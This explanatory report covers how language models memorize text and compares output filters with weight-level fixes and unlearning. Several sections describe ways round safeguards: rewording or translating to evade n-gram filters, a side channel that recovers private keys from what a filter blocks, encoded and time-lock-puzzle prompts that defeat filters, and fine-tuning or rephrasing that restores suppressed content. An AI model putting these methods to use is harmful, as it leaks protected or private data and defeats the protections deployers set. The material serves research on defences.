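# Blocking outputs versus changing the model: fixes for memorized and harmful text in language models

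## What does it mean for a model to have memorized a text?

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting what is likely to come next, based on enormous quantities of existing text. Most of what it writes is new, but some of it is copied. Wired's *GitHub’s Commercial AI Tool Was Built From Open Source Code* (2021) describes how Copilot, an assistant that continues code a programmer has begun, produced a famous function from the 1999 video game Quake III while the developer Armin Ronacher was trying it out. Copilot also attached the wrong licence to the code, according to the essay *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*. The function calculates one divided by the square root of a number, which the game needed for orienting objects in space, as Scientific American's *The mathematical mystery inside the legendary ’90s shooter Quake 3* explains. The listing in Durian Software's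 *How to write your next math function* begins with the line `float Q_rsqrt( float number )` and soon uses the constant 0x5f3759df, which nobody would arrive at by chance. Once a model has memorized the function, a programmer who types the first line can get the rest back word for word.

A developer who wants to stop a model from reproducing memorized text can block the text before it reaches the user, or change the model so that it no longer contains the text. To compare these fixes, we first need to define what it means for a model to contain a text.

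### How weights can hold a passage

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. The model uses these weights to compute, from a sequence of tokens, a probability for every token that could follow. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token a little more probable.

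Usually many continuations stay open. After "The dog barked at the", to take an example from Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, "cat" is more probable than "moon", but neither is certain. In a memorized passage one token dominates at nearly every step. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

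so small differences compound quickly. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 50%, the passage will appear about once in a thousand trillion tries. At 90% per token it appears about once in 200, and at 99% about six times in ten.

Lemley and Cooper report that Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta lets anyone download, generated the whole 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from just a short snippet of its opening. The output was a 99.2% match to the original, and most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling. The procedure was deterministic, so the same prompt produces the same text every time.

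Yet the model contains no file of the book. One can point to the ones and zeros that make up a document on a disk, but even the people who built a model generally cannot say which of its weights hold which sentence. Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning a compressed picture that has lost detail. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) accept the comparison but add that the blur is uneven and some parts of the picture are perfectly sharp.

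Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* seems to be a borderline case. It was also in Llama's training data, but when Lemley and Cooper supplied its first few sentences, the model continued with fluent prose that did not match the book. That prose included the hero's name, James Stark, which was not in the prompt. So the model had learned something about the book, but this procedure did not show that it had memorized the text.

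### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

This report uses Cooper and Grimmelmann's definitions. A model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Regurgitation is the output of such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it. Extraction is the narrower case in which the user set out to get it.

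On these definitions memorization happens during training, and regurgitation is only a symptom. Not everyone saw it that way. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, OpenAI answered that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that with enough squinting one could read the same articles off a toothpick. If the prompt really did all the work, there would be nothing in the model to fix. But a prompt of a few sentences does not contain 300 pages, and the same procedure recovers Harry Potter and fails on *Sandman Slim*. The difference has to lie in the weights. (Whether that makes the model itself a copy in law is a separate question, on which, Lemley and Cooper note, a German and a British court have come out on opposite sides.)

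### The prefix test

Researchers look for memorized passages in a model's output because nobody can read them directly out of the weights. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contains a *k*-token string *p* directly followed by *s*, and the model produces *s* when it is given *p* and always picks its most probable next token. For example, if the training data includes "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

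In the standard version of the test, the tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success only if the model returns the other 50 verbatim (summarized by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, in *Extracting books from production language models*). Cooper (2026) estimates in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that 50 tokens is roughly 37 words.

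The length of the ending matters because a good model can guess short endings that it never saw. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training set, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. With endings of 10 tokens, the model correctly completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was the model guessing predictable text. With endings of 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that was later found to be in the training data. The prompt also must not give away the answer, because a chatbot told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not it has memorized it.

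Passing the test is strong evidence that a model has memorized a passage, but failing it is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because a passage can be in the weights and still be very hard to extract. Cooper and colleagues found that passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had higher probabilities in Llama 3.1 70B than anything in a comparable book by the same author that the model had never seen. Those probabilities were often tiny, however, and only 12.3% of the book would come out verbatim within 100,000 tries. This is awkward for developers, because a text that no user can realistically extract today may become extractable with a later method or after a later change to the model.

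Carlini and colleagues also measured what makes a passage more likely to pass, using the GPT-Neo family of models and a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text:

- **Repetition.** The more often a string occurs in the training data, the more likely it is to be extractable. Strings that occur only a few times seldom come out, but some do.
- **Model size.** A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sample. To check that larger models were not simply better guessers, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had different training data. It completed about 6%, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.
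- **Length of the prompt.** With 50 tokens of context, 33% of the sample was extractable from the largest model; with 450 tokens, 65%.

A longer prompt can only reveal more of what the model's weights already hold, whereas repetition and model size affect memorization during training, and they do so early. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracked Pythia, a family of research models, and found that much of the memorization happened while the model was still learning basic grammar, or even before. A developer therefore probably could not avoid the problem just by stopping training sooner.

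### A passage, a fact, a skill

The Quake function is an easy case for any remedy because its wording is fixed, so a developer can compare the output with the original. The same is true of novels, news articles and song lyrics, apart from minor differences in punctuation.

Some facts about a person, such as a phone number, are fixed strings, but others, such as an illness or home town, can be worded in many ways, and a model may not need to have seen them to state them. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe a model that has learned from the records of many similar people. When a user supplies one person's age and address, the model infers that person's health status, although the developer had left the person's own data out of training. It is also unclear what a request to forget a person covers. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*,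 ask what it would mean for a model to forget Stephen King. It could mean removing his biography, his novels, or every discussion of the film adaptations.

Dangerous know-how has no fixed wording. Instructions for making a bomb can be written as a recipe, a story, a translation or a list of answers to innocent-looking questions, and they draw on chemistry that also appears in school textbooks. Yoon and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well. This is a policy decision that can't be settled by searching the training data.

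### Where a developer can step in

The path of the Quake function from the web to a programmer's screen has five places where a developer can act.

1. **The data.** The developer collects public code, including copies of the function. At this point it is still ordinary text in an ordinary dataset, so the developer can find it and delete it, or cut the copies down to one.
2. **Training.** The training program turns the data into weights. Choices about the size of the model and the way the training runs affect how much it memorizes.
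3. **The finished weights.** The function is now spread through the network. The developer can train the model further or edit the weights directly.
4. **Word-by-word generation.** The programmer types the first line and the model starts to continue it. Software can rule out any token that would complete a forbidden string, or alter the model's internal signals as it runs.
5. **The finished output.** Before the text reaches the screen, a filter can compare it with an index of known code and hold it back.

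A developer can also screen prompts before the model receives them or add standing instructions to every conversation, though Bogen and colleagues consider such instructions generally imprecise.

A *string-level patch* blocks or alters text that matches listed or indexed strings, either during generation or in the finished output, without changing the weights. A *weight-level fix* changes what the weights encode, through changes to the training data, retraining, or unlearning. Unlearning is further training or editing meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Some remedies are neither, such as a semantic classifier, a second model that judges output by its meaning. It leaves the weights alone but does not depend on exact wording.

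A filter like this is part of the service built around the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama gets the weights, including any memorized text they contain, without the developer's filters.

### Suppression and removal

Filters hide text without removing it from the model. Changes to the weights often fail to remove it too, and may only suppress it, which means that the model still encodes the text but is unlikely to output it. Removal means that the model no longer encodes the text.

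Yoon and colleagues consider removal successful if the altered model is indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance, from one trained from scratch on the same data minus the part to be removed. They want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim for this result, and complain that researchers now use it for almost anything that stops a model from answering.

Refusal training illustrates the difference. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples in which the reply declines a certain kind of request. This changes the weights so that the opening words of a refusal become very probable after such a request. But nothing in the procedure requires the passage to disappear, and its tokens may be as probable as before under another prompt. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which rephrasing the question, asking in another language or briefly fine-tuning the model brought back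 material that had supposedly been removed. Cooper, a critic of loose claims in this field, considers it well established that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text that safety training had hidden.

Unlearning methods, which are meant to delete information from a model, can also leave it in place. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 of these methods on image classifiers and looked for the supposedly deleted information in the networks' intermediate layers. With most of the methods, much of it was recoverable. Image classifiers are far simpler than language models, so the result does not carry over directly, but it does show that a model can still contain the information after its weights have been changed and its outputs look correct.

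The survey *SoK* (2025) explains why developers settle for suppression. True removal may require changing every weight, which takes a lot of compute and can damage the model, and even then complete erasure is hard to guarantee.

Removing data also doesn't guarantee that the model will never output it. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model retrained without a certain phone number might still produce it, having learned from other examples what phone numbers look like. This hardly matters for a novel, because no model will recreate 300 pages by chance. But it matters a great deal for dangerous knowledge. A developer can delete a particular paper on making viruses more dangerous, but no one could specify a set *F* that covers what the model has learned from thousands of harmless biology texts.

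## How does a filter that matches strings work?

A filter can block a passage even though nobody knows where it is stored in the model's weights. The developer needs a list of text the model must not output, a fast way to search the list, and a rule for what happens on a match. The list can be short, such as a few hundred books whose publishers have complained, or it can be the model's entire training set.

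### Checking the finished answer

In the simplest design, the model writes an answer, then software compares it with a list of blocked strings. If the software finds a match, it discards the answer and reruns the model with a different random seed until an answer passes. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) calls this retroactive censoring. GitHub Copilot's optional filter is a version of it that looks for matches of about 150 characters with public code. When it finds one, Copilot shows no suggestion instead of generating another.

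This design is easy to add to any model because it only needs the text of the answer, but it works worst on the passages a model has memorized best. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 99.9%. It will then produce the passage in about 95% of runs, and the software will need about 20 runs on average to get anything else. If the model always picks its most probable token, running it again never helps. Ippolito and colleagues also point out that a check on the whole answer misses a common case, in which the model starts with memorized text and then drifts away from it. The user also has to wait, because the software can't show any of the answer until it has checked all of it.

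### Checking every token

Ippolito and colleagues therefore moved the check into the generation process. Their method, MemFree decoding, works on n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. They chose *n* = 10, or roughly seven English words. For each new token:

1. The model computes its probabilities as usual.
2. The software joins a candidate token to the nine tokens before it, including tokens from the user's prompt, and looks up the resulting 10-gram in the list.
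3. If the 10-gram is on the list, the software sets the candidate's probability to zero.
4. The software picks a token from those that remain, by whatever rule it normally uses, and starts again.

If the software always takes the model's most probable token, it can replace a blocked token by going down the ranking until a candidate passes. It doesn't have to run the model again, and it needs only one lookup per candidate because it has already checked all the earlier 10-grams.

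When the model has copied nine tokens of the Quake function exactly, the tenth would complete a listed 10-gram, so the software rules it out and the model uses its second choice, perhaps a different variable name or an extra space. Every 10-gram that contains this substitute is probably new, so the model can return to the original wording until the substitute is ten tokens behind, when the software has to block a token again. This explains why Ippolito and colleagues found that most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes. The method guarantees only that no listed run of ten tokens will appear in full. Runs of nine can still appear, and the result may look very much like the original.

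MemFree needs the model's probabilities, which the developer has but a company renting the model over the internet often doesn't. The filter adds very little time. Ippolito and colleagues ran 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds on a single processor core. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, measured no loss of speed when they added MemFree to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

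### Searching a billion strings

Lookups are this fast because the software checks a Bloom filter, a compact index that Burton Bloom devised in 1970, instead of searching the text itself. The index is a long row of bits, all set to 0 at first. To add a 10-gram, the software puts it through several hash functions. Each function turns the string into a position in the row that looks random but is always the same for that string, and the software sets the bit at that position to 1. To look up a 10-gram, it computes the positions again and reads the bits. If any bit is 0, the 10-gram is not on the list. If all of them are 1, it probably is, although other entries may have set those bits by coincidence.

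So a Bloom filter never misses an entry, but it sometimes raises a false alarm. How often depends on its size. With *N* entries, *m* bits and *k* hash functions, the share of bits that are still 0 is about e^(−kN/m), and a false alarm requires all *k* bits to be 1:

p ≈ (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k.

For a given size, the best choice is k = (m/N) ln 2, which leaves half of the bits at 1. Solving for the size then gives

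m = −N ln p / (ln 2)².

A Bloom filter with a 1% false-positive rate needs about 9.6 bits per entry and seven hash functions. A billion 10-grams therefore take about 1.2 GB. Storing the same 10-grams as token numbers, at two bytes per token, would take 20 GB.

Ippolito and colleagues built their index from the Pile, a public training set of about 800 GB. An index of every 10-gram took up 40.5 GB, or about 34 billion entries by the formula. They reduced this to 1.6 GB by leaving out rare 10-grams, since models mostly memorize repeated text. In their main experiments they indexed only 10-grams that occurred at least ten times, so the filter does not block rarer text that a model has memorized anyway. Leaving out the rare 10-grams weakened the filter only slightly on their test passages, which over-represented repeated text. A GPT-Neo model with six billion parameters reproduced more than 12,000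 of the passages verbatim without the filter and four with it. All four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data.

A 1% error rate applies to every lookup. An answer of 200 tokens contains 191 10-grams, so even if none of them is on the list, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 85%. In MemFree, a false alarm changes only one token. A system that discards the whole answer after a single hit could not work at this rate. It would need a larger index (at one false alarm per million lookups, a billion entries take 3.6 GB) or a rule that ignores isolated hits.

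### How long should a match be?

What counts as copying depends on *n*. If *n* is small, the filter blocks ordinary phrases that thousands of people have written independently, while a large *n* lets the model copy longer stretches before the filter blocks them. A larger *n* also usually makes the index larger, because short n-grams recur often in a corpus, while most long ones are unique and need their own entries.

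Ippolito and colleagues chose a match length of ten tokens by judgement, and say they erred on the side of caution. At this length the filter can block "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", and even the single word "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious", which is more than ten tokens long. To estimate the worst-case damage, they counted how many reference answers from standard language tests a model could not give word for word with the filter on.

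| Reference texts | Texts with at least one blocked 10-gram | Share of all 10-grams blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| Summaries of scientific papers (arXiv set) | 86.8% | 1.4% |
| Summaries of US bills | 88.6% | 3.0% |
| Russian descriptions of facts | 99.6% | 42.9% |

Most of the hits in the first two rows must be accidental, because the index had a false-positive rate of 1%. The scientific summaries are hit more often mainly because they are longer. The bills contain real matches, such as the full titles of laws, which a writer can't rephrase. The Russian figure comes from how the model divides text into tokens. Its vocabulary was designed for English and splits Russian words into many small pieces, so ten tokens may be only a word or two. A developer who serves several languages would need to set *n* separately for each language or count characters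 instead.

Most of this over-blocking disappears if the list contains only works that somebody wants to protect. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) built a list of 10-grams from passages of books. The list blocked 0.14% of ordinary tokens both at 4,935 passages and at 9,870, although Vijayavallabh had expected it to block more as it grew. The larger list held 2.24 million 10-grams, and a Bloom filter of that size would take less than 3 MB. The filter was never triggered on 850 ordinary prompts. On the listed passages, it cut the share of words that a model reproduced in long near-verbatim stretches from 42% to 2%.

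In a study by He and colleagues, the same method worked much less well. They tried values of *n* from 3 to 10 and tested whether MemFree could close at least 75% of the gap in copying between a large model and a small one trained only on openly licensed text. It did so in one of six pairings, and the quality of the writing suffered in that one. The two experiments used different lists, which may account for much of the disagreement. Vijayavallabh listed the exact passages the model had memorized. To imitate realistic use, He's team had a search engine retrieve one passage for each prompt and listed only that, so the filter had nothing useful to block if the search returned the wrong passage. I would not take the 2% as typical of deployed systems, where nobody knows in advance which passages a user will ask for.

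### Rewriting instead of blocking

MemFree changes one token at a time, and the result can be clumsy. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows a MemFree sentence about a hurricane with a stray space in the middle and little else changed. The paper's method, BloomScrub, goes back to checking the finished answer, but it asks a language model to rewrite the parts that match.

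The index is a Bloom filter of every 25-character string in the protected texts, ignoring capitalization, spacing and punctuation. The software slides a 25-character window along the answer, one character at a time, and looks up the string at each position. It joins consecutive hits into one quotation, so 26 hits in a row make a quotation of 50 characters. This also prevents false alarms, since 26 accidental hits in a row are practically impossible.

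If the longest quotation reaches a set limit, such as 50 or 100 characters, the software prompts a second model to paraphrase the answer and completely reword that quotation, then checks the new version. It allows at most five rewrites. If the answer still fails, the software lets it through unless the developer has turned on abstention, in which case it replaces the answer with a refusal.

With abstention on, Zhang and colleagues can certify that no answer contains a verbatim quotation longer than the limit from the indexed texts. This is because every 25-character piece of such a quotation is in the index and a Bloom filter never misses an entry, so the software always finds the whole quotation. Without abstention, there is no such guarantee. In a test on New York Times articles with a limit of 50 characters, 10.9% of the answers still contained a longer quotation after rewriting.

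The certificate covers only the length of verbatim quotations from indexed texts. An answer still passes if it closely paraphrases a protected story or copies an unindexed book word for word. The certificate doesn't cover accuracy either. In one of the paper's examples, the original passage concerns Al-Majeed, an official in Saddam Hussein's regime whose nickname included the word "chemical". After two rewrites, the passage calls him a "chemical engineer".

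### Legitimate quotation

Some long strings have no acceptable paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose name alone exceeds a 50-character limit. Their rewriting model sensibly tends to leave such names unchanged, but if abstention is on, the user then gets a refusal. MemFree would change the name.

A filter that compares strings also can't identify who is entitled to use them. Google Cloud lists "RECITATION" among the reasons why a model may stop generating, and developers have complained that it stops legitimate work. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, Martin_Phee describes extracting information from public documents on the US Food and Drug Administration's website when many requests suddenly began to fail. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas describes trying to translate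 a website and finding that the sources cited for the block were the site's own pages. Someone on the forum replied that the check couldn't be bypassed and suggested making the output more random, which somebody trying to evade a filter might also do. These individual complaints don't show how common the problem is.

### Keeping the index, and keeping the filter on

Someone has to decide what goes into the index and keep it up to date. Adding a book is easy, but a Bloom filter has a planned capacity. If a developer fills an index designed for a 1% error rate with twice the intended number of entries, the rate rises to about 16%. Removing a book, for instance after a publisher has granted a licence, is harder because clearing its bits could also erase parts of other entries, and the filter would then miss text that it should catch. The developer has to rebuild the index or use a structure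 that allows deletion.

The filter also works only while somebody runs it. Ippolito and colleagues publish MemFree as a short Python function that plugs into the software around the model and lowers the score of any forbidden token. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can therefore leave it out.

### What a refusal gives away

A filter built from the training data can leak that data. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) observe that if a filter blocks everything in the training set, then any string the model outputs was not in the training set. An attacker would like to infer that a string was in the training set when the model doesn't output it, but the model may have avoided the string because it was improbable.

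An attacker can test whether the filter blocks a string by making that string very probable. To test "ABCD", the attacker sends the prompt "ABCD ABCD ABCD ABC", which any capable model will continue with "D". If "D" doesn't appear, the filter almost certainly removed it because "ABCD" was in the training data. Where users can switch the filter off, as in Copilot, the attacker can also compare the answers with and without it.

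Debenedetti and colleagues used Copilot's filter to find out when GitHub had last collected its training data. They tested whether the filter blocked pieces of code that programmers had added to a popular project on different dates. With the filter on, Copilot could reproduce all the code added after October 2021, so the collection had probably ended around then.

They also showed that an attacker can recover a secret one token at a time. They simulated a filter on GPT-Neo models that blocked every 20-token string in the training data, and added 1,000 private keys, the long random strings that computers use to prove their identity, to the filter's data. Starting from the standard header of a key file, the attack tried possible next tokens, kept those that the filter blocked, and backtracked when it reached a dead end. It recovered about 90% of the keys, using around 340,000 model queries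 per key. The models had never been trained on these keys, so all the information came from the filter.

Better training can't prevent this leak. Debenedetti and colleagues consider differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence on the weights. This doesn't help, because a single example still decides whether the filter blocks a string.

How much this matters depends on what is in the index. If the index is a list of published novels, an attacker learns only which novels are on it. If it is a training set that contains passwords or medical records, the filter could expose the text it was meant to protect. Indexing only frequently repeated strings would prevent an attacker from using the filter to find a key that occurs once, but the filter would then not block that key if the model had memorized it.

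## How easily does reworded text get past a filter?

To get past a filter that looks for exact runs of ten tokens, it is enough to change every tenth token. Any ten consecutive tokens include exactly one whose position is a multiple of ten. If the tokens at positions 10, 20, 30 and so on are different, the copy contains none of the original's 10-grams and still keeps 90% of its text. Here is the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* with two of its 23 words replaced, counting each word as one token:

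> It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a single **gentleman** in possession of a good fortune, must be in **need** of a wife.

Replacing "man" and "want" in the opening sentence of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* is enough to get it past a filter that blocks exact ten-word matches. The original sentence contains 14 runs of ten words, and none of them appears in the altered version, although most readers would recognize it at once. Even fewer changes are needed when the filter looks for longer matches. If it blocks only exact matches of 150 characters, about one change every 25 words is enough.

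MemFree, a filter that blocks any token that would complete a listed 10-gram, leads the model to make these changes even when nobody plans them.

Filters are much better at catching some kinds of copies than others. A copy may differ from the original in only a few letters or spaces, have all its names changed, be a translation, or tell the same story in entirely new sentences.

### Measuring a near copy

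When exact matching can't settle whether a text is a copy, researchers need to measure how close two texts are. *Edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The altered Austen sentence is two edits from the original if we count words and ten if we count characters, because "man" needs six extra letters to become "gentleman" and all four letters of "want" have to change. Dividing ten by the 123 characters in the longer sentence gives a difference of about 8%.

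*BLEU*, a score that researchers devised for judging machine translations, counts shared n-grams instead. It takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the original, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares:

BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Outputs shorter than the original get a penalty. An exact copy scores 1. For the Austen sentence the shares are 21/23, 18/22, 15/21 and 12/20, so the score is 0.75.

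Ippolito and colleagues counted an output as approximately memorized if its BLEU score against the true continuation was above 0.75. They chose this threshold by reading examples, and warn that it could miss some copies and include outputs that a human judge might not regard as copies. Missed copies look like the bigger problem, since all the examples they examined above the threshold were plainly copied, and so were some below it. A long passage with every tenth word replaced would score (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6)^(1/4), or about 0.74, and would not count.

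### Misspellings, spaces and capitals

In 2022, Ippolito's team ran their main experiment on GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. MemFree stopped almost all verbatim copying, but the filtered outputs still averaged around 0.6 BLEU against the real continuations at every model size.

The substitutions in the sample outputs are often tiny. When the filter blocked the word "Wildlife" in the name of a California agency, the model wrote "Wild" and then "ife". Elsewhere it changed "claim" to "claims", wrote "French Quarter" with a lowercase q, and replaced "said" with "answered". Many outputs then diverged from the original, as intended. Those that stayed closest to it, with scores above 0.9, were mostly lists of numbers or repetitive text, where the model can easily return to the original after a forced change. In 0.16% of cases, the filter noticeably increased the similarity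 because blocking one token accidentally steered the model towards the memorized text.

The same paper also measured how much copying an exact-match check would miss in unfiltered outputs. In the worst case, twice as many outputs passed the 0.75 threshold as matched the original exactly. So up to half of the copying by this measure would have got past a filter that compares whole continuations, without anyone trying to evade it.

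In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in newer models. They counted a 50-token continuation as near-verbatim if it was within five token edits of the original. A passage was extractable if the model would produce a matching continuation at least once in a thousand tries. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages tested were extractable verbatim and 2.57% near-verbatim. Hardly any Wikipedia passages written after the model's training passed either test, so the near-verbatim matches were not just lucky guesses.

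A memorized passage can have many near copies, and their probabilities add up. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 produced one passage of *The Great Gatsby* word for word about one time in seven, and some version within five edits at least seven times in ten. The number of passages extractable only in near-verbatim form also grows with model size. In the same novel, it rose from 76 for the smallest Llama 2 model to 1,606 for the largest. A typical difference from the original was a space after a dash.

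These figures overstate what MemFree would miss, because Cooper and colleagues did not apply a filter. Five edits in 50 tokens can defeat a 10-gram filter only if they are spread out evenly. If they all fall in one clause, the filter can still match long stretches of the original.

The prompt can also change the form of the output. Ippolito and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and two sizes of Google's PaLM, which were leading models at the time. They prompted each model with the first 100 words of documents it had probably memorized, including software licences, speeches, novels and song lyrics. They used four versions of each prompt: the original, one with every space doubled, one in lower case and one in capitals. The models generally continued in the prompt's style. The table shows how many of GPT-3's continuations were approximately memorized.

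| Documents | GPT-3 version | Original | Doubled spaces | Lower case | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 open-source licences | first | 23 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| 42 open-source licences | second | 30 | 25 | 25 | 13 |
| 100 famous speeches | first | 20 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| 100 famous speeches | second | 12 | 6 | 11 | 3 |

Altered formatting made the models reproduce less memorized text, and capitals had the strongest effect. But the text they still reproduced would no longer match a stored string letter for letter. Doubled spaces affected the two versions of GPT-3 very differently, though they were reportedly the same size. The larger PaLM model reproduced much more than the smaller one. Nobody outside the two companies knew the training data, so the researchers could not test a real filter on these models, but the experiment shows what such a filter would have had to catch.

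Developers can easily fix this weakness by making the filter ignore capitals, spaces and punctuation, as BloomScrub does. This would remove every change made in the GPT-3 and PaLM test, but not misspellings or synonyms.

### Translation and renaming

A programmer can rename every variable in a function without changing what it does. The name `number` occurs several times within a few lines of the Quake function, so replacing it breaks many of the runs of text that a filter would look for. Copilot's filter missed the function when the prompt used French variable names. A French translation of Austen's sentence shares no run of words with the English one, and the two would score as almost unrelated on BLEU and edit distance.

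A model can produce a reworded copy of a text only if it has memorized the original and can apply a new style while reciting it. Ippolito and colleagues therefore expect the problem to get harder as models improve, because developers can't list in advance every style a capable model could apply. A filter could catch code with renamed variables by replacing every name with a placeholder before comparing it with the original, which is a standard idea in plagiarism detection. To catch a translation, it would need to translate the output back and allow for different word choices.

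### Retelling the story

A model can also reproduce the plot and characters of a novel without copying any of its sentences. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) measured this separately from literal copying.

To test for literal copying, the researchers gave models 200 words from one of 16 copyrighted novels and checked whether the next 50 words came back almost exactly. To test for retelling, they used 118 novels with human-written summaries in CliffsNotes study guides. GPT-4 picked out about twenty important events from each summary. The researchers then gave the tested model the beginning of a story based on one of these events and told it to write an original story. A smaller language model checked which of the novel's other events appeared in the result, and a program searched for the names of the novel's characters, excluding any already in the prompt. A story counted as copying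 events if it contained more than five of them, and as copying characters if it contained more than three.

| Model | Filter | Literal copying | Copied events | Copied characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | none | 2.4% | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | MemFree | 0.3% | 3.8% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | none | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |

MemFree removed most of the literal copying but left non-literal copying essentially unchanged. A standing instruction not to copy existing works did even less, and literal copying by Llama 3 70B rose slightly, to 11.0%. Low rates of literal copying can also understate how much small models copy. Llama 3 8B copied text in only 0.2% of cases but fictional characters in 4.5%.

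The figures for events are less certain than the others. When human annotators checked a sample, they agreed with only 68% of the events the automatic judge found, compared with 93% of the characters. But the same judge scored the stories generated with and without MemFree, so its mistakes are unlikely to hide a large effect of the filter.

Changing the weights reduced retelling in some models. The version of Llama 3 70B that Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 0.2% for literal copying, 1.2% for events and 4.2% for characters. But its score for answering questions about the books was also lower, at 30 instead of 40 out of 100. Meta has not published the data it used, so Chen and colleagues couldn't tell which part of the training was responsible. Fine-tuning doesn't always help. One openly documented recipe raised event copying in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 0.3% to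 1.5%.

Whether this is a failure of the filter depends on what the developer wants to prevent. A retelling isn't regurgitation, and a user who asks for a plot summary should get one. But copyright law protects more than exact wording. An American court explained in 1930 that otherwise "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". A list of blocked strings gives a developer almost no protection against that kind of copying.

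### Can any filter judge meaning?

If matching exact strings is too narrow, a developer could try to filter by meaning. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no such filter can work in general, and give two proofs.

Under Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can reliably recognize all malicious code a model might write. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. But they point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too.

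Their second proof covers outputs of limited length and relies on codes:

1. If a text is forbidden, an encoded version of it should also be forbidden whenever the user can decode it.
2. Assume that the model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
3. Take any permitted answer, such as a weather report. Some reversible code turns a forbidden text into exactly this weather report.
4. The filter sees only the answer and can't know whether the user has that code, so it has to block the weather report.
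5. The same reasoning applies to every other answer. A consistent filter must therefore allow everything or nothing.

The logic is sound, but the assumptions are very strong. The user has to want the forbidden text and arrange a code for it. A programmer who gets the Quake function by accident has done neither. The model has to apply the code without mistakes, which is more realistic if it can run programs. The filter also has to judge the answer alone. Glukhov's team say that their strict result does not cover a filter that also reads the user's instructions, where it could see a request to encode the answer. In step 3, a code that turns a chapter of a novel into an ordinary weather report would need to be so specific that the user would practically have to own the chapter already. Simple codes are more practical, but their output looks like gibberish, which a filter can treat as suspicious.

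The paper's third argument applies to all filters, including those that match strings. A user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. This is a serious problem for filters meant to block malicious software, whose parts often have legitimate uses. The method is much less practical for extracting a book. If each piece has to be shorter than a 10-gram, or about seven words, a novel of 70,000 words would take some 10,000 requests.

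Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use the fact that a filter usually has much less computing power than the model it guards. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to solve. A user hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle. The model has time to solve it but the filter does not, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. A related proof covers filters that check the model's answers, and holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model.

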